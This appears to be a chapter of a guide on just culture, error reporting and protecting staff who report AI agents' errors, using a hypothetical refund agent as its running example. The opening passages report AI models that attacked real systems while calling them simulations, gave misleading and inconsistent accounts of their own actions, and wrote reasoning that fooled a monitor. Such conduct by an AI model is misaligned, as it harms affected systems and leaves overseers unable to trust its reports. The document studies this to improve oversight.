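Investigators can check a model's account of what it did against the log, but its account of why it did it, or of what it would usually do, is much harder to check. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behavior with how they behaved. The correlation was 0.04, almost zero, and the models understated their harmful behavior.

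In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, as they had written in their reasoning, that everything was a simulation. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

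The models' answers also changed with the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, but 27% of the time when told that its note was private. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had permission to enter the real company's system, but when asked who had given it permission, it always said that it had none. An investigator who asks the refund agent why it paid twice may therefore get an explanation that depends on how the question is worded.

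Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the attack as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. It is safer to have a monitor judge the actions both with and without the reasoning, because removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the research model's case, the monitor reacted only to the model's own remarks about harm.

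### What monitoring agents does to trust

A run log also records the people who use the agent, including their instructions and working hours. After its incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of advanced agents to catch dangerous behavior by models. Monitoring on that scale inevitably also covers a lot of employees' work.

How this affects error reporting is mostly guesswork, though the hospital surveys give some reason for concern. If a manager reprimands approvers over the 65 unreported overrides, they may conclude that correcting the agent is risky. Staff may also stop reporting errors because they assume the monitor has detected them, as some hospital staff apparently assumed a colleague would report an error.

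Logs can also protect employees. If an approver accepted a $4,000 refund because the agent's summary gave the wrong price, the log is proof of that, and it is harder for the company to blame the approver alone. Employees are more likely to see logs as protection if they know what will be recorded before monitoring starts and if their managers can't use the logs to rate them. Reviewers can work with codes instead of staff names and ask for a name only when they need to question the person. The company can report overrides by type of error, so that engineers know what to fix and approvers aren't ranked.

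## Protecting the people who report

A company can protect an employee who reports an error by hiding their identity, promising not to use the report against them, or both. Identities are hard to hide when the error involves an AI agent, because the run log usually shows who handled the case. The promise therefore matters more, and staff need to know exactly what it covers.

### Anonymous, confidential and named reports

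| | Who knows the author | Effect on trust | Follow-up questions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nobody | High, if staff believe it | Usually impossible | General announcements only |
| Confidential | A few trusted people | Depends on those people | Possible | Personal |
| Named | Everyone who reads the report | Low, unless staff have seen reporters treated well | Easy | Personal and quick |

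In the research that Wei and Heim reviewed, some people feared being identified even in an anonymous system. Anonymity also rules out most follow-up questions and any personal feedback.

Investigators can't easily question an anonymous reporter. A run log helps because it records many of the details they would ask about, but it can't show how an approver spotted the error or whether they had seen it before. Some companies could use a web mailbox that gives each anonymous reporter a random code. The reporter can return with the code to read and answer the investigator's questions, but many people will never come back.

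Wei and Heim think that anonymity suits reporters who had no part in the incident, especially when the purpose is accountability. When the purpose is learning and the reporters may share responsibility, they think confidential or named reports can work if the reporters get extra assurances. Refund approvers are in that position, so the company should make confidential reports the default and keep an anonymous mailbox for people who don't trust the arrangement. A rising share of anonymous reports probably means that trust is falling.

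### How a run log identifies the reporter

Suppose the refund company has 12 approvers and someone anonymously reports the $4,000 refund for a desk lamp. The log records the account of the approver who handled the case. Even if the company deletes that field, the log still shows that the case came up at 10:40 on a Tuesday. Four approvers were working then, and only one of them handles home goods, so a manager can identify that person by checking the log against the staff schedule.

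A manager who guesses who reported an error may be wrong. If a colleague at the next desk noticed the error and reported it, the manager may resent an approver who said nothing.

The company's safeguards can reveal that someone filed a report. If each report stops the deletion of one log, anyone who can see the list of preserved logs can see which cases staff reported. The company can hide which logs came from reports by also preserving logs that it samples at random and logs that its monitor flags.

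Most people who work on an error don't need to know who found it:

| Person | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | The whole report and log | – |
| Engineer | Instructions, tool replies and the agent's actions | Author, approver and exact time |
| Team manager | Type of error and the planned fix | Author and how the error came to light |
| Other staff | Lessons from several cases together | Any single case |

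Putting errors from every source into one list also helps. In the decimal-point example, the engineers can receive all four cases together without learning which one a person reported.

These measures can't reliably hide who reported an error in a team of 12, and the team's manager may need the full logs for everyday work. The company should therefore tell staff that colleagues may guess who made a report, and forbid managers from trying to find out.

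### How NASA's system protects pilots

The aviation reporting system combines a hidden name with a limited promise. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how it works:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends a report to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines.
2. NASA screens the report. It sends information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and information about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.
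3. If the analysts need more detail, they contact the author, whose name is on a separate strip of the form.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the author as a receipt. Except in cases of crimes and accidents, it keeps no copy.
5. NASA deletes anything that could identify the author or other people in the report. It then promptly passes on any urgent safety information.

A report starts out confidential and becomes anonymous once NASA has asked the reporter its questions. According to the FAA, nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has run the program.

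The FAA has also promised not to seek these reports or use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. But it may learn of the same event in another way. If a pilot flies at the wrong altitude, for example, a controller may report it separately. The FAA can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all these conditions hold:

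- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days.

The returned strip provides that proof. The 10 days run from the violation or from the date the pilot became aware of it, or should have. An earlier policy counted only from the violation, and AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report* calls the change fairer to pilots.

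This waiver spares a pilot the suspension, but the violation stays on their record and could prevent them from getting another waiver for five years.

### What a company can copy

The refund company can start by choosing a recipient outside the reporter's line of management, such as someone in internal audit or a safety officer who answers to the board. The recipient should have no say in the reporter's pay, performance rating or discipline. An outside firm would be more independent but would know less about the agent. NASA deals with a similar problem by hiring people who know the work. It says its staff include active and retired pilots, and retired controllers and mechanics.

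Organizations can also easily copy the dated receipt and a time limit for reporting that starts when the employee notices the error. AI errors can stay hidden for weeks, so a limit that started when the agent ran would exclude many honest reports.

The company can't copy the separation between NASA and the FAA, because it owns both the reports and the logs, and its executives could overrule an internal recipient. Requiring a second signature makes overruling harder. *Just Policy* (Brugger and Sirucek, 2011) describes how American Airlines did this for its maintenance staff in 2011. A small, neutral group ran the main investigation. If it found that an employee had been reckless, both the director of maintenance and a union safety coordinator had to approve the finding.

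The two people who held those jobs wrote the article, so they had reason to present the policy well. They still wrote that trust was their biggest challenge, because some union members doubted the company would stick to the policy. A company without a union could let staff elect the second signatory.

### Legal protection in health care

Denmark's patient safety law, which took effect on January 1, 2004, requires health professionals to report adverse events. In return, it bars employers, health authorities and courts from punishing them for reporting. The protection covers only the report, so a patient's complaint about the same mistake could still lead to discipline based on other evidence.

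The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects safety reports and analyses that a hospital sends to a patient safety organization, a body the federal government lists for this purpose. The law calls this material "patient safety work product." In general, the other side in a lawsuit can't demand it or use it as evidence, and regulators can't use it in disciplinary proceedings. The law also bars hospitals from punishing employees who make such reports in good faith.

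The Act doesn't protect the patient's medical record or anything else that exists outside the reporting system. A judge can release protected material for a criminal trial after reviewing it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Reports required by another law may also be unprotected. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the Act to withhold incident records that state law required it to keep.

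### Two clinicians whom juries convicted

RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In December 2017 she meant to give a patient the sedative Versed before a scan. She typed "VE" into an automated drug cabinet, used its override function and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died.

Vaught admitted the error immediately. The hospital dismissed her and settled with the family but didn't tell regulators, who learned of the error from an anonymous tip in 2018. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

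Prosecutors used electronic records from the drug cabinet and her recorded interview with state investigators, in which she admitted being distracted. Nothing in public accounts of the trial suggests that they used a protected safety report. The 2005 Act couldn't have kept out the interview or the cabinet records, because neither was patient safety work product. An AI agent's run log would probably be just as available to a court.

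Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee pediatrician in Leicester, England. Six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis under her care in February 2011, on a day when the hospital was short of doctors and a computer failure delayed test results. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. The High Court removed her from the medical register in January 2018, at the request of the doctors' regulator, the General Medical Council. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision that August.

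Trainee doctors in Britain write reflections on their mistakes, and many doctors came to believe that prosecutors had used hers. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defense, said her training portfolio was not in evidence before the jury. The case against her was about the boy's treatment and relied on medical records and expert witnesses. Doctors also argued about a separate form in which her supervising consultant had recorded a conversation with her after the death. The regulator later said it wouldn't ask doctors for reflective notes when investigating them, but a court still can.

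Measured effects of either case on reporting are hard to find. Many nurses and doctors said they would be more guarded, which is evidence of fear but not of fewer reports. England's national count of patient safety incidents continued to rise after 2018, but it includes many minor events reported by nurses, so it could have risen even if junior doctors became less candid. The mistaken belief about Bawa-Garba's portfolio also suggests that staff may react to what they think happened to a colleague, so a company should say precisely what it used and what it didn't.

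### Can a court demand reports about an AI agent?

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 can protect a report about an AI error that a hospital sends to a patient safety organization. Neither the United States nor the EU has a comparable law for AI error reports in general. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't prevent a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy.

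The refund company has to rely on ordinary legal privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared because litigation is expected. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a customer who sues could still ask for the run log and question the approver.

Privilege also restricts learning, because a company that shares a document widely may lose the protection. After a 2019 data breach, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report. The bank would have commissioned similar work without a lawsuit, and it had given the report to dozens of employees, four regulators and its accountant. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often discourage data breach investigators from writing down findings or recommendations, which may help in court but leaves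 engineers with less to learn from.

A company can limit the legal risk from written reports by keeping routine ones short and factual, and by assuming that a court may read them. A lawyer can run a separate investigation when someone is likely to sue. Fixing the fault is less risky than managers may fear, because American federal courts generally don't admit later repairs as proof of negligence.

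### Whistleblower laws for AI workers

Whistleblower laws protect people who disclose serious dangers or violations of the law. Most reports about an AI agent's errors concern neither.

| | Routine error report | SB 53's added protections | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any wrong or unintended result | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act |
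| Protected people | Whoever the company's policy covers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and some others |
| Recipient | The company's chosen recipient | Certain people in the company, the state attorney general or a federal authority | The company or a public authority |
| Feedback | The company decides | Monthly, from large developers | Normally within three months |

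In SB 53, the California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as an AI model escaping its developer's control. Double shipping refunds would not meet this definition, even in large numbers.

Large developers of frontier models must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must update the person who made a disclosure on the investigation and any action taken, so the channel needs a way to reach someone who reports anonymously. Officers and directors see the disclosures at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them. In a lawsuit, the employee must first show that protected activity probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, to a higher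 standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in the law. It doesn't protect contractors, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages. Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim under the ban if their name leaked and their employer retaliated.

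California's older whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It could protect an approver who reported that the refund agent was illegally withholding customers' money.

The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act itself. Under the directive, organizations with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel and must keep the reporter's identity confidential. The directive also covers consumer protection, so some refund problems could qualify. A company can't expect an approver to work out which law applies before reporting a problem, so its own promise of protection should cover every report.

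### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and didn't connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, *Controversy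 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

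Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and when she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

At the end of October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) added that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why that justified dismissing them.

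OpenAI hasn't published enough evidence for outsiders to decide between these accounts. It may have good reasons to keep the details private, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Both sides could also be partly right if the three broke a rule that the company hadn't made clear or didn't usually enforce.

Most of the dispute is about contact with outsiders rather than internal reports of an agent's errors. SB 53 might not have helped the researchers, because its list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. Wang's case is closer to routine error reporting. If her account is complete, she reported her own mistake at once and the company later gave that mistake as a reason for dismissing her. Employees who believe her may hesitate to report their own mistakes.

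The researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, though nobody has measured this. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Any company that wants its staff to discuss errors with suppliers or auditors needs a similar written rule. If it dismisses someone who recently reported an error, it should also have someone outside that employee's management line check that the report played no part in the decision.

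### A sample promise to staff

The refund company might write:

> If you report an AI agent's error within ten days of noticing it, we will not use your report to discipline you, rate your work or set your pay, even if you approved the error or used an AI tool we had not allowed. Your report goes to the safety officer, who does not work for your manager. Only the safety officer and one deputy will see your name, though colleagues may still guess it from the case. Trying to find out who reported an error, or treating that person worse, is misconduct. If we learn about the same error in another way, we may investigate it, but we will not punish an honest mistake that you reported in time. This promise does not cover crimes, deliberate harm or recklessness. Before we can discipline you for recklessness, the safety officer and an elected staff representative must both agree that you were reckless.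 We cannot stop a court, the police or a regulator from demanding your report or acting on it. If we have to hand it over, we will leave out your name where the law allows, and tell you first if we can. We will reply to your report within a week and later tell you what we changed, or why we changed nothing. You can also go to a public authority at any time, and this promise does not limit your legal right to do so.

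## Deciding when a person is at fault

The refund company's promise to its staff doesn't cover recklessness, so someone has to decide which acts were reckless. Brugger and Sirucek write that managers at American Airlines used to react to a costly mistake by "disciplining the last person who touched the airplane". Just culture programs try to prevent this by making managers answer the same questions about everyone. James Reason, David Marx and England's National Health Service (NHS) have each produced a set of questions, and the different sets can lead to different verdicts on the same act.

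### Reason's decision tree

Reason published his decision tree in 1997. An investigator takes one unsafe act and works through these questions:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorized substance? If so, the investigator checks whether a medical condition explains it.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety rule? If the rule was available, clear, correct and workable, the act may have been reckless. If it wasn't, the system caused the violation.
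4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If not, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience. If there were none, the error may have been negligent.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? If so, they may need training, but the error still counts as blameless.

The fourth question is the substitution test. The investigator imagines a colleague with the same training in the same situation, knowing only what the person knew at the time. If that colleague would probably have made the same error, punishing the person leaves the danger in place for whoever takes over.

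An interview in Vijayan (2025), *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, shows what happens without the test. Senior staff at a laboratory taught newcomers to fill centrifuge tubes by eye, although the procedure required weighing them. When the centrifuge exploded, people blamed its last user for not balancing the tubes, but nobody in the laboratory was balancing them. The laboratory then set up a booking system, which few people used.

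In most workplaces the substitution test is a thought experiment, but the refund company can run it with actual colleagues. It can put the misleading summary into the queues of ten other approvers late on a busy day, with the payment blocked. If seven of them approve it, the original approver passes the test. The company has to decide in advance how many colleagues must make the error, because neither Reason's tree nor the NHS versions of the test set a number. It should also tell staff beforehand that it runs these tests, and the results should not affect anyone's rating.

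### Marx's three kinds of behavior

Marx's method depends on the choice a person made. American Airlines based its 2011 policy for maintenance staff on his three categories, and the definitions below are the airline's.

| Behavior | Definition | Response | Example at the refund company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Unintentionally doing the wrong thing | Support the person and fix the system | Approver misreads $4,000 as $400 |
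| At-risk behavior | A choice that adds risk, which the person doesn't see or wrongly thinks is justified | Coach the person and remove the incentive | Approver stops opening orders because the summaries are usually right |
| Reckless behavior | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline | Approver is told that today's summaries are wrong and still approves them unread |

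Brugger and Sirucek found that at-risk behavior was the most common problem at the airline and that recklessness was rare. Shortcuts spread because they usually work, and each success makes people more confident. When a whole crew had adopted a shortcut, the airline coached both the crew and its managers.

AI agents make this kind of drift more likely. If an agent's summaries are right 98% of the time, an approver who relies on them and never opens an order will also be right 98% of the time and will finish much earlier than a careful colleague.

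Whether behavior was at-risk or reckless depends on what the person knew. Investigators can see from a run log which warning was on the screen, but they have to use training records, earlier warnings and the approver's own account to infer whether the approver read or believed it, so two honest investigators may disagree.

### The NHS guide and its replacement

The NHS turned Reason's work into a flowchart for managers in 2018. NHS England's *A just culture guide* tells managers to use it only when they already suspect that a staff member needs support or management to work safely, and not to use it in routine safety investigations. The Being fair tool replaced the guide in 2025, according to AHCS's *NHS England launch “Being Fair” tool for fair responses to safety incidents*. The new tool uses nearly the same tests in a different order.

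| Step | 2018 guide | 2025 tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention to cause harm | Substitution test |
| 2 | Health, including substance abuse | Foresight test |
| 3 | Foresight test | Recklessness, willful neglect or intention to cause harm |
| 4 | Substitution test | Health, including substance use |
| 5 | Mitigating circumstances | Mitigating circumstances |

*A just culture guide*, in a copy from EPUT, an NHS trust in Essex, reproduces the 2018 version of the foresight test. Managers answer whether there was an agreed protocol or accepted practice, whether it was workable and in routine use, and whether the person knowingly departed from it. If any answer is "no", action against the individual is unlikely to be appropriate. The substitution test works in a similar way, and it also protects people who missed their team's training or lacked normal supervision. Anyone who reaches the end of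 the guide without mitigating circumstances may face anything from extra training to discipline.

NHS England's *Being fair tool* has stricter conditions of use. A review of the whole system must have started, and someone from patient safety and someone from the workforce team must use it together. They start with the substitution test, so they consider whether colleagues would have acted the same way in the same situation before they consider the person's motives.

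The 2025 tool protects staff less in two respects, though. It no longer includes the question of whether the person knowingly departed from a protocol, so someone who broke a rule by accident can now reach the final step. Managers can also continue the assessment if they still suspect recklessness, even when colleagues would have done the same. Under the 2018 guide, passing this substitution test ended the assessment.

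Managers have to judge each act separately. NHS England's *Scenarios to support training in using a just culture guide* (2022) tells trainers to consider one action, or failure to act, by one staff member at a time.

### Judging the act and not its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Suppose two approvers each accept a refund without opening the order. One refund is correct and the other pays $4,000 on a $400 order. Both approvers took the same risk with the same information, and their results differed only by luck.

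If all 12 approvers skip the check and the company disciplines the one who lets a bad refund through, the other 11 are still skipping it. They may think their colleague was unlucky, and they now have a reason to hide their own mistakes.

In *Punitive Cultures in the Healthcare Workforce Put Patients and Workers at Risk*, Schabacker, who runs the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, describes the same habit in hospitals. When staff under pressure silence an alarm or skip an identity check, they are trying to get everything done quickly, and hospitals condemn the shortcut when the result is bad. In ECRI's *Analysis of punitive workplace cultures across industries signals improvements are still needed*, Marx says organizations should judge the quality of people's choices, not the results.

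This principle can also lead to discipline when nothing went wrong. If an engineer recklessly gives an agent control of the payment system and by luck no money goes missing, the company should respond as it would if it had lost a million dollars.

Results still matter for other decisions, such as how much to pay a customer, whether to tell a regulator and how quickly to fix the fault. The company can keep results out of the decision about blame by giving the people who judge the case a file that describes only what the person knew and did.

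That won't remove all the bias, because companies mostly investigate errors that did harm, so unlucky people are more likely to face an investigation. The company could also give the judges a few harmless cases from its log sample in which someone took the same shortcut. If the judges would discipline only the person whose shortcut cost money, the outcome is still biasing them.

### Four cases at the refund company

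After a holiday sale, an approver has 300 large refunds to decide in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, or 90 seconds each. A company rule requires approvers to open every order, which takes three minutes, so following it would take 15 hours. At the end of the shift, the tired approver accepts the last refund, whose summary lists a $400 order as $4,000.

The approver should face no discipline under any of the four procedures, because the rule was unworkable and most colleagues would have made the same mistake. Under Marx's method, the approval would be a human error if the approver misread the figures, or at-risk behavior if the approver had stopped opening orders. The run log might show that the approver spent two seconds on the case, which looks careless unless compared with colleagues' times that day. The company should also examine the manager's separate decision to set that workload.

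Suppose a company forbids engineers to let an AI agent edit live customer records without the security team's consent. The approval process works but takes two days, so everyone on the team skips it and grants access directly. When one engineer does this, the agent overwrites 500 addresses.

The procedures disagree on this case. Under Reason's tree, the act may be reckless whatever colleagues do, because the engineer knowingly broke a workable rule. Under the 2018 guide, managers would probably take no action against the engineer, because the rule wasn't in routine use. The 2025 tool leads to the same result unless managers suspect recklessness. Marx's method would probably class granting the access as at-risk behavior and lead to coaching for the whole team, but a note from the engineer beforehand saying "this could wipe the database" would point to recklessness.

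An employee pastes a customer's long complaint into a banned personal chatbot and sends back the chatbot's reply, which promises a free replacement that the policy doesn't allow. When the customer asks for the replacement, the employee hides the use of the chatbot by deleting the chat and telling the manager that they misremembered the policy.

Using the chatbot and hiding that use are separate acts. Suppose the employee had been trained, and colleagues used the approved tool, which worked well. Using the chatbot might then count as reckless in Reason's tree, and both NHS procedures would lead to the question of whether there were mitigating circumstances. Under Marx's method, the employee might need only coaching if they honestly thought the chatbot was harmless.

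The lie is harder to excuse, because the employee knew that the customer was relying on a false promise and kept the company from correcting it. If the employee had reported the error in time, the company's promise not to punish people who report would have covered even the use of the banned tool. But if most colleagues would also have lied out of fear, the employee could pass the substitution test in the 2018 guide. That would be a poor reason to excuse the lie, but the company would learn that staff don't believe its promise.

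Suppose a company requires two people to approve large refunds. A manager with the authority to change this safeguard removes the second approver to save $6,000 a month, and a few weeks later a $4,000 error goes through.

The manager broke no rule, so the foresight test in either NHS procedure has no protocol to compare the decision with. Other managers under the same pressure might have made the same cut. These procedures work better for judging people who follow rules than people who write them, so a company that relied on them could examine an approver's actions in detail and barely examine the manager's decision.

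Marx's categories work better here because they apply to any choice. If the second approver was catching two errors a month worth $3,000, removing that approver was reasonable even though a bad refund followed. If the manager knew the approver was catching ten errors a month worth $15,000, the removal was hard to justify even if nothing had gone wrong yet. If the manager never checked what the approver was catching, that was probably at-risk behavior.

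| Case | Reason's tree | Marx's categories | 2018 NHS guide | 2025 NHS tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired approver | Blameless, or caused by the system | Support or coaching | No individual action | No individual action |
| Engineer follows team habit | Possibly reckless | Coaching for the team, unless reckless | No individual action | No individual action, unless reckless |
| Employee uses banned tool | Possibly reckless | Coaching, unless reckless | Training to discipline | Training to discipline |
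| Employee hides it | Possibly reckless | Discipline likely | Discipline possible, unless colleagues would hide it too | Discipline possible |
| Manager removes approver | Probably blameless | Depends on what the manager knew | No individual action | No individual action, unless reckless |

The company should choose its procedure before it has a case to judge, because a manager who chooses afterwards can pick the procedure that gives the verdict they want. The 2025 order is a good start because it begins with the system. The company should add Marx's question about what the person knew, and apply it to managers' decisions about staffing, permissions and safeguards as well as to the actions of approvers and engineers.

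### Why the agent can't take the blame

People who are disciplined can lose money, status or a job, which gives them a reason to act differently. The refund agent has none of these to lose. The company can switch it off or rewrite its instructions, which may well prevent the next error, but people choose and pay for that repair, and they can get it wrong. The agent can also write an apology, but its next run may start from the same model and instructions.

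Blaming the agent can also end an investigation too early. Even if the agent did misread the order, people chose the model, wrote the policy, set the permissions and decided how many refunds each approver would handle. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers took less responsibility for documents when they thought an AI employee had written them. Blaming the agent gives everyone in a company a similar excuse.

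An error can happen without anyone being at fault. In the decimal-point case, a tool changed its number format and no code compared the refund with the order. Perhaps nobody made a mistake that a careful colleague would have avoided. The company still has to repay its customers, explain the error and fix its cause, but it can assign those jobs to named people without punishing them.

### What an employment lawyer advises

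Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the Canadian law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, thinks employers should treat AI as an ordinary work tool. In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), she says discipline is appropriate if an employee ignores a rule about approved tools, doesn't review the output and sends a client a damaging mistake. She says the same about an employee who breaks the rules by putting confidential information into an AI tool. She views the situation differently if an employee followed the policy, used judgment and checked the information but still made a mistake.

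Lapointe also advises employers to set the rules first. They should say which tools are approved, what information staff may enter, when a person must review the output and what to do when something goes wrong. Employers should investigate each case and avoid fixed penalties for particular mistakes.

Much of this fits just culture, but Lapointe puts more weight on whether the employee verified the output and followed procedure. The tired approver might face discipline under that standard for not opening the order. A manager following the just culture procedures would first establish whether anyone could have checked 300 orders in a day. Lapointe's example also includes damage to the company, so a manager who applies it should not let the size of the loss decide the case. This is one Canadian lawyer's advice, and the law on discipline and dismissal differs between countries.

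The same article reports an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources, in which 43% of the employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Lapointe warns against assuming that everyone who feels blamed was disciplined unfairly, and the survey figure doesn't show how many were. But 41% of the heads of human resources believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI outputs. If that is true of refund approvers, the company can't reasonably punish them for failing to overrule the agent.

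### Have just culture programs reduced blame?

*An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) compared a survey of 270 American hospitals with public quality ratings and a federal survey of safety culture. Of those hospitals, 211 (78%) said they had adopted just culture. More than half reported a positive impact and 27% saw no effect, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*.

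Edwards found no link between just culture and the quality ratings, and no improvement in whether staff felt their hospital responded to errors without punishment. Physician's Weekly (2018) reports that only 25 hospitals had staff reports of their own errors among their three main sources of cases for peer review, and these hospitals were no more likely than others to have adopted just culture. The 33 hospitals that rated just culture's impact as strongly positive did have somewhat better peer review. Managers also rated their hospitals' response to errors about 20% higher than staff did, so a company that asks only its managers will probably get an overly positive answer.

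The study is a weak test of just culture itself because hospitals reported their own adoption. Barger's *Gap Assessment of Hospitals’ Adoption of the Just Culture Principles* reports that many Pennsylvania hospitals interested in a just culture project thought they might have overstated how fully they had adopted just culture. Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having “Just Cultures?”* (2018) asks whether a hospital that still has a culture of blame can have adopted just culture at all.

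If every failure means that a hospital didn't really adopt the program, no result could ever count against it. Whether hospitals really adopted it is still a fair question, and a better study would check how they treated people who made errors. Until someone does that, Edwards's results show that announcing a just culture policy is not enough.

### What the federal survey can and can't show

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, collects surveys of hospital staff. In the chart Edwards published, the average share of positive answers about nonpunitive response to error rose from about 42% to about 44% in a decade. More recent figures look much better, with an average positive score of 64% for "Response to Error" in *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Famolaro, Hare and colleagues, 2021).

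Most of that apparent jump could come from a new questionnaire. The survey's developers randomly gave staff in 25 hospitals either the old version or the new one. Scores were an average of seven points higher with the new version on most comparable questions (Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues, *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*). Response to error was among the topics with the largest differences (Sorra, *AHRQ Surveys on Patient Safety Culture Hospital Survey Version 2.0*). The new version also covers learning from errors and support for staff, so it measures something slightly different.

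The new score was still 64% in 2024, with 284,036 respondents in 445 hospitals, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. Hospitals volunteer for the database, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* states that they don't represent all American hospitals.

The differences between hospitals are more striking than the trend. In 2021, their scores on response to error ranged from 34% to 91%. Some of that spread comes from hospitals with few respondents, but even the middle half of hospitals scored anywhere from 59% to 69%. On one question, an average of only 58% of staff disagreed that a report feels like writing up the person and not the problem.

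### An analysis by a seller of just culture programs

ECRI and The Just Culture Company, which Marx founded, recently analyzed two decades of the federal survey and thousands of their own data points from 12 industries. They say that about 60% of health care workers believe their organization responds to errors without punishment, and that committed organizations can improve the rate of punitive responses by as much as 35% in one year.

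ECRI bought The Just Culture Company in 2024 and sells the company's decision algorithm, training and progress index. The analysis could still be right despite this financial interest, but "as high as" describes the best result, not the typical one. A buyer should ask what share of clients improved, and whether similar organizations without the program improved too.

Police, aviation and emergency medical services ranked as the most punitive toward human error, and education, research laboratories and health care as the least. This is surprising because aviation has the best-known reporting system, while only 2 of the 15 laboratory workers Vijayan interviewed said their managers encouraged reporting. Vijayan recruited this small group through personal contacts, so the interviews can't overturn the ranking. An industry can also be punitive in general and still get many reports if it protects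 the people who file them.

### Objections to the procedures

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects that a flowchart doesn't settle who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. *Restorative Just Culture*, by Kaur, de Boer and colleagues including Dekker, summarizes his argument that someone with power still decides what counts as reckless, and that a person's place in the hierarchy affects whether a punishment seems just. The refund company's manager may find it easy to call an engineer's shortcut reckless while calling their own cost cut a business decision.

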